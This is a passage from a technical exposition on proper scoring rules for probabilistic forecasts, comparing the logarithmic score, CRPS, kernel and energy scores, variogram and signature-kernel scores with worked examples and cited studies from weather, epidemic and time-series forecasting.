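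Rainfall forecasts are a milder case. They give a positive probability to exactly zero rain, so they have no ordinary density there. Gneiting and Raftery note that a specially defined density would solve this, but they find it more compelling to score the cumulative distribution function directly.

For a point forecast, the logarithmic score is infinite unless the forecast is exactly right, while the CRPS equals the absolute error. If y = 5, the CRPS is 5 for a point forecast of 0 and 4.44 for N(0,1). Weather researchers therefore use the CRPS to score single runs and ensembles on the same scale, as in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026).

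Even when a density exists, a forecaster can exploit the logarithmic score. Suppose an instrument records outcomes to one decimal place, and a forecaster moves half of the probability in N(0,1) into spikes at 0.0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on, each with a standard deviation of one millionth. The density at every recordable value rises by a factor of about 20,000, so every logarithmic score improves by 9.9, and thinner spikes would improve the scores further. The CRPS hardly changes, because no probability has moved by more than 0.05. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 machine-learning competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. An evaluator who wants to keep the logarithmic score can avoid the problem by applying it to the probabilities of the recordable values instead of the density.

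The freedom from densities matters most for simulators, which are programs that produce random outcomes without giving their probabilities. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, train a neural network g that turns covariates x and random noise ε into an outcome. For each training case they draw twice and minimize the average of

|y − g(x,ε)| − ½ |g(x,ε) − g(x,ε')|,

which estimates the energy score. One of their tests concerns the presence or absence of 242 plant species in arctic vegetation plots. There are 2²⁴² possible patterns and only 600 training plots. The network matched or beat specialized models at predicting which species occur together, and one fit took seconds on a graphics processor, against minutes to hours for the other joint models.

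This advantage disappears when the model already produces a density. In *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Du and Aslett (2026) forecast a chaotic system with a network that outputs mixtures of normal distributions, and they train and evaluate it with the logarithmic score. They point out that the most successful machine-learning systems, including language models, are classifiers trained on a criterion equivalent to this score.

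### Should near misses count?

Suppose a second forecast for the outcome 5 is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.188. It has almost the same density at 5 as N(0,1), so the logarithmic scores are nearly equal, at 13.39 for the second forecast and 13.42 for N(0,1). The CRPS is 0.89 for the second forecast and 4.44 for N(0,1), and the MMD scores are 0.75 and 1.57. Both forecasts were overconfident, since each missed by at least five of its own standard deviations, but the second missed by 1 unit and N(0,1) missed by 5.

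Defenders of the logarithmic score think it is right to treat the two alike. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions deserve credit only for the probability they gave to the immediate neighbourhood of the true value. This requirement is *locality*, and it singles out the logarithmic score. The reason is easiest to see when the outcome falls into one of several categories. Let the penalty be s(p), where p is the forecast probability of the category that occurred. A forecaster who believes in probabilities q₁, …, qₙ chooses p₁, …, pₙ to minimize

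Σᵢ qᵢ s(pᵢ), with Σᵢ pᵢ = 1.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one category to another brings no gain, so qᵢ s'(pᵢ) must be the same for every category. A proper score has its minimum at p = q, so q s'(q) must be equal for any two probabilities that can occur together in a forecast. With three or more categories, this forces q s'(q) to be a constant −a, and therefore

s(q) = −a log q + constant.

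With only two categories, the argument fails because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the Brier score is also local. For densities, Waghmare and Ziegel prove that the logarithmic score is, up to constants, the only differentiable proper rule that depends only on the density at the outcome. More rules qualify if the score may also depend on the density's derivatives at that point.

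One advantage of the logarithmic score's locality is that its rankings stay the same when forecasts are expressed as the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall. This change multiplies every forecast's density at the outcome by the same factor. The CRPS keeps its rankings under shifts and changes of unit, but a nonlinear transformation such as the logarithm can change them.

Atmospheric scientists rejected locality and proposed scores that are sensitive to distance. Their objection is strong when the outcome is a quantity. If the temperature turns out to be 5 °C, a forecast of 4 °C is more useful than a forecast of 0 °C. Locality is much more attractive when the categories have no natural distance, as in identifying which of several bacteria caused an infection, because there may be no near misses to reward.

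The CRPS and the energy score are also in the unit of the outcome, so if the outcomes are temperatures in degrees Celsius, the CRPS of 4.44 in the example means 4.44 °C. The logarithmic score has no such unit. Converting the temperatures to Fahrenheit adds log 1.8 to it, raising it from 13.42 to 14.01. Only differences between logarithmic scores stay the same when the unit changes.

### Bettors and other users

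Those differences can be interpreted as betting returns. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from N(0,1), and a bettor spreads all of their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to the logistic forecast above. When y occurs, the bettor's money is multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at y. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two logarithmic scores. At y = 5 the difference is 4.95, so the money grows by a factor of about 140. Over repeated bets the factors multiply and the scores add up, so the bettor with the best total logarithmic score ends up richest. The score's divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much longer messages become on average when their code assumes the wrong distribution. The public forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is a kernel score.

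Most users of forecasts don't place bets like these. Many have to decide whether to pay a cost c for protection against an event that would otherwise cost them 1. A user who trusts the forecast probability p will pay if p is larger than c. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let the users' costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average cost is

½p² + y(1 − p) = ½(p − y)² + ½y.

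Users with perfect foresight would pay ½y on average, and the avoidable part of the cost is half the Brier score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so it is twice the avoidable cost, summed over users at every possible threshold.

The logarithmic score for an event is also an average of this kind, but it weights users by 1/(c(1 − c)), as Gneiting and Raftery show by an equivalent route. Most of the weight is therefore on users whose protection costs either very little or almost as much as the loss. This explains the scores for the normal and logistic forecasts. For the event "the outcome is at least 5", the two probabilities lead to different decisions only if c lies between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 8,700. The CRPS spreads users evenly over c, so only about 0.01% of them fall in this range and the score hardly separates the forecasts. An insurer or a nuclear regulator may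 be in this group, and the logarithmic score suits them better.

### Outliers and efficiency

The choice of score matters for fitting a model as well as for judging one. Suppose an analyst fits a normal forecast with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation σ to data in which 99% of the outcomes follow N(0,1) and the other 1% are all 10 because of a faulty sensor. Maximum likelihood sets σ² to the average squared outcome, 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, which gives σ = 1.41. If the faulty readings are 20, σ is 2.23.

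The CRPS of a faulty reading is almost exactly 10 − σ/√π. It grows with the size of the reading, but its slope in σ is always −0.56, so every reading that is far enough out has the same effect on the fit. Minimizing the average CRPS gives σ = 1.02, so minimum-CRPS fitting is robust even though the CRPS is unbounded. The MMD score gives 1.01, because the observation term for a distant reading is nearly flat. A bounded kernel matters more when an evaluator averages the scores of fixed forecasts, where one reading of 1000 adds almost 1000 to the total CRPS but less than 2 to the total MMD score. A bounded kernel also limits the effect of changing one member of a submitted sample, a property that Zawadzki and Lahaie use.

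This robustness makes estimates less precise if the model is correct, because maximum likelihood then extracts as much information from a large sample as any well-behaved method can. The slope of the CRPS in the forecast mean is 1 − 2Φ(z), where z is the standardized outcome and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This slope is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. The average curvature is 1/√π. Dividing the variance of the slope by the squared curvature gives π/3, so the large-sample variance of the estimated mean is about 1.05 times that of maximum likelihood. The table gives this result and those for the other cases, with data from N(0,1).

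| Fitting criterion | Outcomes needed for an equally precise mean | Outcomes needed for an equally precise standard deviation | Fitted σ with 1% of readings at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| CRPS | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| MMD score, l = 1 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.01 |

So an analyst who fits by minimum CRPS needs 24% more data to estimate the spread equally well. That is a small disadvantage if some readings might be faulty. But if the readings of 10 are real, a normal distribution with σ = 1.02 gives them far too little probability, and one with σ = 1.41 is not much better. A distribution with heavier tails would fix this.

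### The same model fitted both ways

Minimum-CRPS fitting is common in weather forecasting and is spreading in machine learning. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) uses it to train networks that correct weather ensembles. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) attributes the recent popularity of the CRPS partly to known problems with likelihood as a training criterion, and lists several recent atmospheric models trained with the CRPS. Roordink and Hess observe one such problem in *Scoring rule nets*, which is that maximum likelihood sometimes overestimates variance. They add that the problem is worst for vector outcomes, where no alternative to maximum likelihood is widely accepted and the energy score has weaknesses, including low sensitivity to correlation.

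Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, compared minimum CRPS with maximum likelihood on identical models. The models used regression to correct the mean and spread of temperature forecasts from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The data contained 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations from 11 places in central Europe, covering 2011 to 2016 and lead times of 6 to 96 hours. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 311 combinations of place and lead time, using both methods with normal, logistic and Student's t distributions, and tested every model on data held out from the fitting.

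With the normal distribution, fitting by CRPS and fitting by likelihood gave clearly different forecasts. At an Alpine site, the CRPS-fitted models had narrower 90% prediction intervals at all lead times. At some lead times these intervals contained too few observations, while those of the likelihood-fitted models contained too many. In 24-hour forecasts for that site, the likelihood fit was too wide in the middle of the distribution. The CRPS fit was better there, but too many observations fell in its tails. Under each score, the models fitted with that score did best.

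The disagreement nearly vanished with Student's t distribution, whose tails can adapt to the data. The t models also had a better CRPS than the normal models in 80% of the 311 cases when fitted by CRPS and in 86% when fitted by likelihood. They had a better logarithmic score in 93% and 97% of cases, respectively.

Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated 5,000 pairs of forecasts and observations from a logistic distribution, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted logistic models, the likelihood and the CRPS both recovered the true coefficients on average, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less, as the theory predicts. When they fitted normal models, the likelihood fit gave a wider forecast than the CRPS fit. They treat a gap between the two fits as a warning that the assumed distribution is wrong, a useful check that anyone can run by fitting a model twice, once with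 each criterion. They do not recommend one criterion over the other.

A more recent comparison explains why the CRPS tends to reward narrower forecasts. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, ask which of two opposite errors a score punishes more. The answer for the CRPS follows from two properties in the previous section, symmetry and homogeneity. Let D(s) be the divergence from forecasting a distribution stretched by a factor s when the truth is the unstretched one. Swapping forecast and truth leaves the divergence unchanged, and shrinking both by the factor s then divides it by s. Therefore

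D(1/s) = D(s)/s,

so a forecast that is too narrow by some factor always costs less than one that is too wide by the same factor. The table applies this to normal forecasts when the truth is N(0,1).

| Forecast variance | Excess logarithmic score | Excess CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (too wide) | 0.097 | 0.0199 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.153 | 0.0141 |

The two scores rank these forecasts in opposite orders. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS and the energy score favor the narrower forecast for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. Which one the logarithmic score favors depends on the family, though it is the wider forecast in most of the scale families they examined.

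They found the same pattern in real rankings. In the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many research teams' forecasts of deaths, the hub's own combined forecast came first under both scores. Below it, the team ranked sixth under the logarithmic score was second under the CRPS, and the team ranked fourth under the logarithmic score was eighth under the CRPS. Teams with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and teams with narrow forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS. The same happened in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, a contest in forecasting retail sales.

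## When do kernel scores rank forecasts badly, and how much does the choice of kernel matter?

In the Covid-19 rankings, teams changed places when the score changed, although both scores were strictly proper. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution, if anyone forecasts it, comes first in the long run. The order of the other forecasts depends on the score, and changing the kernel can reverse it, as can switching from the CRPS to the logarithmic score.

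### When all proper scores agree

Suppose forecaster A knows everything forecaster B knows and more, and both report the correct distribution given what they know. Given A's information, the outcome follows A's forecast, so by propriety A's expected score is at least as good as B's under every proper rule. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves this and shows that proper rules can disagree about which forecaster is better if each knows something the other does not, if a model is wrong, or if its parameters are estimated from limited data. Real forecasters rarely avoid all three problems.

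In one of Patton's simulations, two kernel scores rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite order. The outcomes imitate daily stock returns, with volatility that changes over time and a longer left tail. One forecaster issues a normal distribution with the variance of the past 100 days, which has the wrong shape. The other issues the empirical distribution of the past 100 returns, which can take any shape but is noisy. Over 10,000 simulated days, the normal forecast has the better CRPS, but the empirical forecast does better on a threshold-weighted CRPS that puts enough weight on the left tail. Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce the exact score in advance, so that forecasters with imperfect models can fit their models to that score.

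The agreement result can also be used to check published rankings. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) simulates normal outcomes with mean 0 and a variance of 4/7 in seven cases out of eight and 4 in the eighth. A "climatological" forecaster always issues the mixture of the two normal distributions, and a "confident" forecaster always issues the narrow one. In a sample of 2,000 outcomes, the confident forecaster had the better CRPS, 0.54 against 0.55. In the long run, the climatological forecaster must score better under every strictly proper score, because neither forecaster uses any information about the individual case and the mixture is the correct forecast without it. The exact expected CRPS is 0.531 for the climatological forecaster and 0.533 for the confident one. The CRPS hardly separates them, although the confident forecaster's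 standard deviation is too small by a factor of 2.6 whenever the outcome is volatile.

The rippled normal distribution showed that a forecast can have a nearly optimal score without being nearly right, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) makes the same point about strictly proper scores in general. The kernel determines which forecasts count as nearly right, and four kinds of error show how much the choice of kernel matters.

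### Volatile cases dominate an average

A perfect normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.564σ. Evaluators usually average scores over many places or days, and σ differs between them. The cost of an error grows with σ too. If a forecast's standard deviation is wrong by a factor s, the expected CRPS rises by

σ [√(2(1 + s²)/π) − (1 + s)/√π].

The table gives the score penalty for one error at each of two sites, a calm one with σ = 0.1 and a volatile one with σ = 1. The last column is for the scaled CRPS, defined below.

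| Error | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score | Excess scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread doubled at the calm site | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.137 |
| Spread 30% too wide at the volatile site | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The forecaster who doubled the spread at the calm site gets the better average CRPS over the two sites. The same problem arises when statisticians test a spatial model by predicting each station from the others. Isolated stations have the most uncertain predictions, so the average CRPS depends mostly on them.

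Bolin and Wallin call a score *locally scale invariant* if a small error in location or spread, measured in units of the true σ, incurs the same penalty whatever σ is. The logarithmic score has this property. For the CRPS the penalty is proportional to σ, and for the squared error of the mean it is proportional to σ². Requiring the score itself to stay the same when forecast and outcome are rescaled by the same factor would be too strong, because such a score could not depend on how sharp the forecast is.

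Their remedy is the *scaled CRPS*, which in the convention used here (lower is better) is

SCRPS(P,y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X'| + ½ log E|X − X'|.

It uses the same two expectations as the CRPS, so it is as easy to compute, including for ensembles. Stretching the forecast and the outcome by a factor c leaves the ratio alone and adds ½ log c, which is the same for every forecaster. The proof of propriety is short. Let a be E|X − X'| under the forecast P and b the same quantity under the truth Q. The divergence of the CRPS is never negative, so E|X − Y| is at least (a + b)/2, and the expected score of P is at least

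½ + b/(2a) + ½ log a.

This is smallest at a = b, where it equals 1 + ½ log b, the expected score of the honest forecast.

The scaled CRPS is not a kernel score, because its divergence is not symmetric. For a normal distribution, the penalty is 0.235 for forecasting half the true spread and 0.137 for forecasting double, whereas the CRPS penalizes the narrow forecast less. The scaled CRPS is undefined for a point forecast, where E|X − X'| is zero, so it cannot be used to score a single model run or a rainfall ensemble in which every member is dry.

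Sometimes the evaluator wants larger cases to count for more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A locally scale invariant score removes the extra weight of large counties, so a person in a small county counts for more than a person in a large one.

Evaluators who compare methods on thousands of time series often use simpler corrections. One is to divide each series' score by a measure of its scale. If that measure comes from past data, it depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome, so the score remains proper. Another is to rank the methods on each series and average the ranks, which requires no measure of scale. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging ranks can favor the wrong forecast. The paper drew 100,000 short test sets from N(0,1) and compared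 the true distribution with N(0, 0.85²). With four outcomes per set, the CRPS favored the true distribution whether scores or ranks were averaged. When only the forecasts' 99% quantiles were scored, however, the average rank was 1.91 for the true distribution and 1.09 for the narrow one. Most short test sets contain no outcome above either 99% quantile, and on those sets the lower quantile always scores better. An average of scores includes the full size of its rare large penalties, but an average of ranks records only that it ranked second on those sets. Average ranks favored the true distribution only with 100 outcomes per set. Corani and colleagues therefore trust the mean scaled score when the two methods disagree. In their tests on real sales and demand data, changing the measure of scale did not change which of two models had the better mean scaled score.

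### Wrong correlations cost little under the energy score

A forecast for several quantities can predict each one correctly but still misjudge how they move together. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, measured how much this error worsens the energy score. They simulated 1,000 pairs of outcomes at a time from a bivariate normal distribution and scored a perfect forecaster and an imperfect one, each represented by 1,000 draws. They reported the percentage by which the imperfect forecaster's average score was worse.

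The largest penalty for a wrong correlation was about 7%, for a forecaster who assumed independence when the two outcomes were always equal. When the true correlation was 0.8, the penalty stayed below 4% for every forecast between independence and perfect correlation, and was less than 2% for a forecast of 0.4. Exact calculation gives 7.4% for assuming independence when the outcomes are always equal, 2.9% for assuming independence when the correlation is 0.8, and 1.0% for forecasting 0.4 in that case. The largest possible penalty rises with the number of coordinates, but only to about 15%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeats the experiment with negative correlations and finds the same pattern, with a forecast of 0.3 changing the score by only 5% when the true correlation is −0.8.

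Those percentages matter when both forecasts are wrong, because the ranking then depends on how heavily the score penalizes each error. If the true correlation is 0.8, ignoring it worsens the score as much as placing both means a quarter of a standard deviation too high. A forecaster with the right correlation but means 0.3 standard deviations too high therefore scores worse on average than one who has the right means but treats the quantities as unrelated, and collecting more outcomes doesn't change that. Someone deciding how much reserve power to hold for several wind farms might prefer the opposite order, since the risk is that output drops at all the farms at once.

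But a score can detect an error with little data even when the percentage is small, because both forecasters face the same outcomes and most of the noise in their scores cancels in the difference. The percentage also depends on a convention, since adding a term in y alone to a score changes every percentage but no ranking. A better measure is the number of outcomes after which the honest forecaster's average lead equals two standard errors. The table gives approximate values for the bivariate normal example with a true correlation of 0.8, assuming the scores are computed exactly. It includes the variogram score, explained below.

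| Forecast correlation | Excess energy score | Outcomes needed, energy score | Outcomes needed, variogram score | Outcomes needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 20 | 29 | 19 |

In this example the energy score detects a wrong correlation about as fast as the logarithmic score. The comparison covers only one pair of quantities and forecasts with the correct distribution for each one separately. Pinson and Tastu warn that sampling error may hide the differences as the dimension grows, because the score is only estimated from an ensemble.

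The *variogram score* addresses the trade-off between errors. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, borrowed the idea from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much measurements differ between pairs of places. For each pair of coordinates i and j, the score compares the difference that occurred with the difference the forecast expected:

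VS(P,y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The weights wᵢⱼ are nonnegative, and the power p is often 0.5, as in the table above. The variogram score is a kernel score of the simplest kind, the squared error of a mean, applied to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p instead of to the outcome. If the true correlation is 0.8, ignoring it raises the expected variogram score by 136%. In simulations, Scheuerer and Hamill found their score distinctly more sensitive to wrong correlations than the existing alternatives, and a case study of wind speed forecasts at five wind farm sites in Colorado confirmed this.

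The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on differences between coordinates, so making a correct temperature forecast 50 degrees warmer everywhere does not change its score. Adding the energy score fixes this, because a sum of kernels is a kernel and the sum is strictly proper whenever the energy score is. The relative weight of the two scores then determines how much errors in location count compared with errors in dependence. The energy score alone also sets this balance, but implicitly.

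### The bandwidth decides which error is worse

Unlike the CRPS, the Gaussian MMD score has a bandwidth l that must be chosen. In this example, the true distribution is N(0, 1). One forecast, N(0.5, 1), has a slightly wrong mean, and the other, N(0, 2²), has twice the correct standard deviation. Every expectation has a closed form, so the numbers below are exact up to rounding.

| Bandwidth l | Expected score of the true distribution | Excess for N(0.5, 1) | Excess for N(0, 2²) |
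|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.0085 | 0.0165 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.00000007 |

At bandwidths up to 3, the misplaced forecast scores better. At 10 and above, the forecast with double the spread scores better, and at 100 its excess is about 370 times smaller. With a very wide kernel, the score depends on little besides the mean, and that forecast has the right mean.

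The excesses are tiny at both ends of the table, but this alone does not make the scores useless, because for a forecast with a density the noise shrinks in the same proportion as the differences. With a very narrow kernel, the rankings are close to those of the quadratic score, which are reasonable.

If the kernel is too narrow, the score cannot distinguish good ensembles from bad ones. When no member lies within a few bandwidths of the outcome or of another member, every kernel value is effectively zero except those between a point and itself, so any ensemble of m members scores 1 + 1/m. A ten-member ensemble centred on the right temperature and one that is 50 degrees off both score 1.1. The same problem occurs in high dimensions, even at bandwidths that look sensible. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution with 100 coordinates are typically about 14 apart, so their kernel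 value with l = 1 is about 10⁻⁴³.

The *median heuristic*, the usual default, sets l to the median distance between pairs of data points. For normal data in one dimension this is 0.95 standard deviations, and for the 100 coordinates it is about 14, which brings the typical similarity back to 0.61. The heuristic guards against both extremes, but it uses the same scale for every purpose. Suppose outcomes fall in three equally likely clusters centred at −10, 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The median distance is about 9.5 because most pairs lie in different clusters. With that bandwidth, a forecast that doubles the width of every cluster is penalized no more than one that shifts the whole distribution by 0.17. With a bandwidth of 1, the penalty is as large as for a shift of 0.7.

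If the median is taken over points from the forecast, the forecaster controls the kernel and the score is no longer proper. Suppose outcomes come from N(0,1). The honest forecast then has an expected score of 0.44, but a normal forecast with an enormous standard deviation gets a better score, 0.18, because the bandwidth becomes so large that the kernel barely distinguishes between outcomes. Taking the median over past outcomes avoids this, as long as the evaluator fixes the bandwidth before the forecasts come in.

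An evaluator who doesn't want to pick one scale can add up scores for several bandwidths. The energy score takes this to the limit. For any distance r,

r = √(2/π) ∫₀^∞ (1 − exp(−r²/(2l²))) dl,

and therefore

energy score = (1/√(2π)) ∫₀^∞ (Gaussian MMD score with bandwidth l) dl.

The energy score weights all bandwidths equally, as does the CRPS in one dimension. In the example, the CRPS excess is 0.070 for the misplaced forecast and 0.092 for the wide one, so the CRPS ranks the misplaced forecast higher, as the narrower bandwidths do.

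### Rare events

Many users care mostly about extremes such as floods or heat waves, but judging forecasters only on the days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration. Suppose the outcomes follow N(0,1) and forecasts are scored only on days with an outcome above 2, about one day in 44. On those days the correct forecast, N(0,1), has an average CRPS of 1.82, while a forecaster who issues N(2,1) every day gets 0.33. Over all days the correct forecast scores much better, 0.56 against 1.54.

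Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) changes which forecast has the best expected score. If a forecaster believes the density is q, the expected weighted score is the integral of S(P,y) w(y) q(y), so the best report is the density proportional to w(y) q(y). Scoring only the extreme days is the special case in which w is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. Skill scores that divide each score by a reference forecast's score for the same outcome have the same fault, because the division is a weight that depends on y.

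The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this fault because it applies a function v to the forecast and the outcome before computing the ordinary CRPS. The same method works for any kernel, since replacing k(x,x') by k(v(x), v(x')) gives a proper score for any v. The score includes every day, and it penalizes false alarms on days when the outcome is below the threshold. In the example, with the threshold at 2, the honest forecast has an expected threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.008, and the forecaster who always issues N(2,1) has 0.119. The score is strictly proper only for the part of the distribution that v leaves intact, so two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score.

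Weighting doesn't remove a deeper limit. Suppose the truth is a mixture that gives probability 1 − ε to ordinary outcomes with distribution P and probability ε to a catastrophe with distribution H. A forecaster who omits the catastrophe issues P. The two mean embeddings differ by ε(K_H − K_P), so the divergence is

ε² MMD²(P,H).

The expected penalty for leaving a catastrophe out of a forecast is proportional to the square of its probability under a kernel score. Suppose the outcome is drawn from H = N(100,1), the catastrophe, with probability ε = 1/1000, and otherwise from P = N(0,1). Compared with forecasting the true mixture, forecasting P alone adds about 0.0001 to the expected CRPS and about a millionth to the expected Gaussian MMD score with l = 1, but about 5 to the expected logarithmic score.

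*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses a general version of this problem, in which a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution under any proper score. The paper suggests that evaluating with several scores at once might get around this result. It takes the view that proper scores are good for ranking imperfect forecasts but offer no gain in deciding whether a tail is right or wrong.

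### Signature kernels for whole paths

A forecast of hourly electricity demand for the next four days is a distribution over paths. If an evaluator treats each path as one long vector and uses the energy score, the score does not depend on the order of the hours, so shuffling them in the same way in the forecast and the outcome leaves it unchanged.

The *signature* of a path is a description that depends on order. It is an infinite list of integrals along the path. The first entries are the total change in each variable. The next ones are double integrals,

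∫∫_{s<t} dxᵢ(s) dxⱼ(t),

which measure how far variable i moved before variable j did. Higher entries do the same for three or more moves. Suppose two variables each rise from 0 to 1. If variable 1 moves first and variable 2 follows, the entry for "1 before 2" is 1 and the entry for "2 before 1" is 0. If variable 2 moves first, the entries are swapped, although the total changes are identical. The signature doesn't depend on the speed at which the path is travelled, so users who care about timing add time as an extra variable.

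The *signature kernel* of two paths is the inner product of their signatures. Nobody has to compute the infinite list. The kernel is the final value K(S,T) of the solution of the equation

∂²K/∂s∂t = ⟨x'(s), y'(t)⟩ K(s,t), with K = 1 along both starting edges,

where x' and y' are the rates of change of the two paths. Equations of this type are called Goursat problems. A computer solves it on a grid, with the steps of one path along one side and those of the other path along the other. In the simplest scheme, each new corner of a cell comes from the three corners already known:

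K_new = K_left + K_below + (⟨Δx, Δy⟩ − 1) K_corner.

Accuracy requires a fine grid. For two straight paths whose total changes have an inner product of 1, a single cell gives 2, but the exact value is 2.28. Cells on the same diagonal don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel, and the number of successive steps grows only with the sum of the two path lengths. An ensemble of m paths needs one grid for each pair of members and one for each member paired with the outcome.

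Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, use this kernel in an MMD score. Large values make the equation overflow, so they standardize the paths first and compute in double precision. They also pass the values through a Laplace kernel before taking signatures, because a Gaussian kernel tends to saturate when paths have many coordinates. Their second family of scores targets extremes by censoring, a technique they take from Ramon de Punder and colleagues. Censoring replaces a path outside a region of interest, with some probability, by a single reference path, the average of the training data. This works like the function v above, except that the evaluator can define the region by how useful a whole path is for a decision.

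They first tested sensitivity to dependence with simulated series whose variables were correlated with one another and over time. The table shows the scores of three corrupted forecasts as multiples of the true process's score, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Score | No correlation over time | No correlation between variables | Added jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 2.07 ± 0.05 |
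| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 2.93 ± 0.08 |
| Variogram score | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Signature MMD | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.88 ± 0.13 |
| Censored signature MMD | 1.21 ± 0.19 | 1.26 ± 0.19 | 5.36 ± 1.89 |

Redhead and colleagues write that the standard scores reward the forecast without correlation over time, but their figures show ties. The CRPS has to tie because they compute it for each value separately. The signature scores rank the forecasts correctly, but for the two missing correlations they do so by only one to two standard deviations. The results are ratios of scores, so the earlier caution about percentages also applies.

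The evidence from decisions is stronger, though it depends on the task. Redhead and colleagues simulated decision makers who acted on the forecasts of several pretrained time-series models, and tested which scores picked the model that led to the best decisions. In 20 trials of choosing computing capacity, the censored signature scores and the variogram score picked the best model every time, the plain signature score picked it 16 times, and the CRPS and the energy score never did. In 20 trials of allocating money between currencies, only the score censored for that task did well, picking the best model 16 times. The plain signature score never picked it, and its overall ranking of the models agreed less well with decision quality than the CRPS ranking did.

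One test on electricity demand during extreme weather compared each score's ranking of the models with a ranking by how well the models predicted the events themselves. For tropical storms, the rank correlation was 0.74 for the signature score, 0.86 for the version censored for total load, and 0.23 for the CRPS. These figures come from five storms, and no type of weather in the test had more than 17 events. For ordinary rain showers, a score based on single quantiles did best.

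In their benchmark on road traffic data, the signature score and the CRPS, both proper, ranked real forecasting models differently. Of the five models with results, Chronos-2 had the best signature score but the second-worst CRPS, about 25% higher than that of Moirai, which had the best CRPS.

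## What has to be integrated to compute a kernel score exactly?

The choice of kernel also decides how hard a score is to compute. In terms of the mean embedding, every kernel score is

S_k(P,y) = K_PP − 2 K_P(y) + k(y,y),

where K_P(y) = E k(X,y) is the embedding of the forecast at the outcome, and K_PP = E k(X,X') is the average of K_P over the forecast itself. The last term needs no integration, so the score is exact whenever K_P(y) and K_PP are both exact. If the outcome has d coordinates, K_P(y) is an integral over d variables and K_PP is an integral over 2d.

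K_PP does not depend on the outcome, so an evaluator computes it once per forecast, however many outcomes the forecast is scored against. With a Gaussian kernel, an exact formula for the score at every outcome must also give K_PP, because K_P(y) shrinks to zero and the score approaches K_PP + 1 as the outcome moves far from the forecast.

### Four meanings of "exact"

For the forecast N(0,1), the outcome 0 and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, the score has the closed form 1/√3 − √2 + 1 ≈ 0.163137.

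For an ensemble, the score is an exact finite sum. An ensemble with members at −1 and 1 scores 0.355 at the outcome 0. If those members were drawn from N(0,1), this value is only a rough estimate of the score of N(0,1) itself.

A one-dimensional integral is nearly as good as a closed form. When outcomes are single numbers, the frequency formula of Waghmare and Ziegel is such an integral. In the example it is

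∫ (exp(−u²/2) − 1)² exp(−u²/2) du / √(2π).

Summing the integrand at 33 evenly spaced points between −8 and 8 and multiplying by the spacing gives the closed-form value with an error of about 4 × 10⁻¹², small enough to treat the result as exact in practice.

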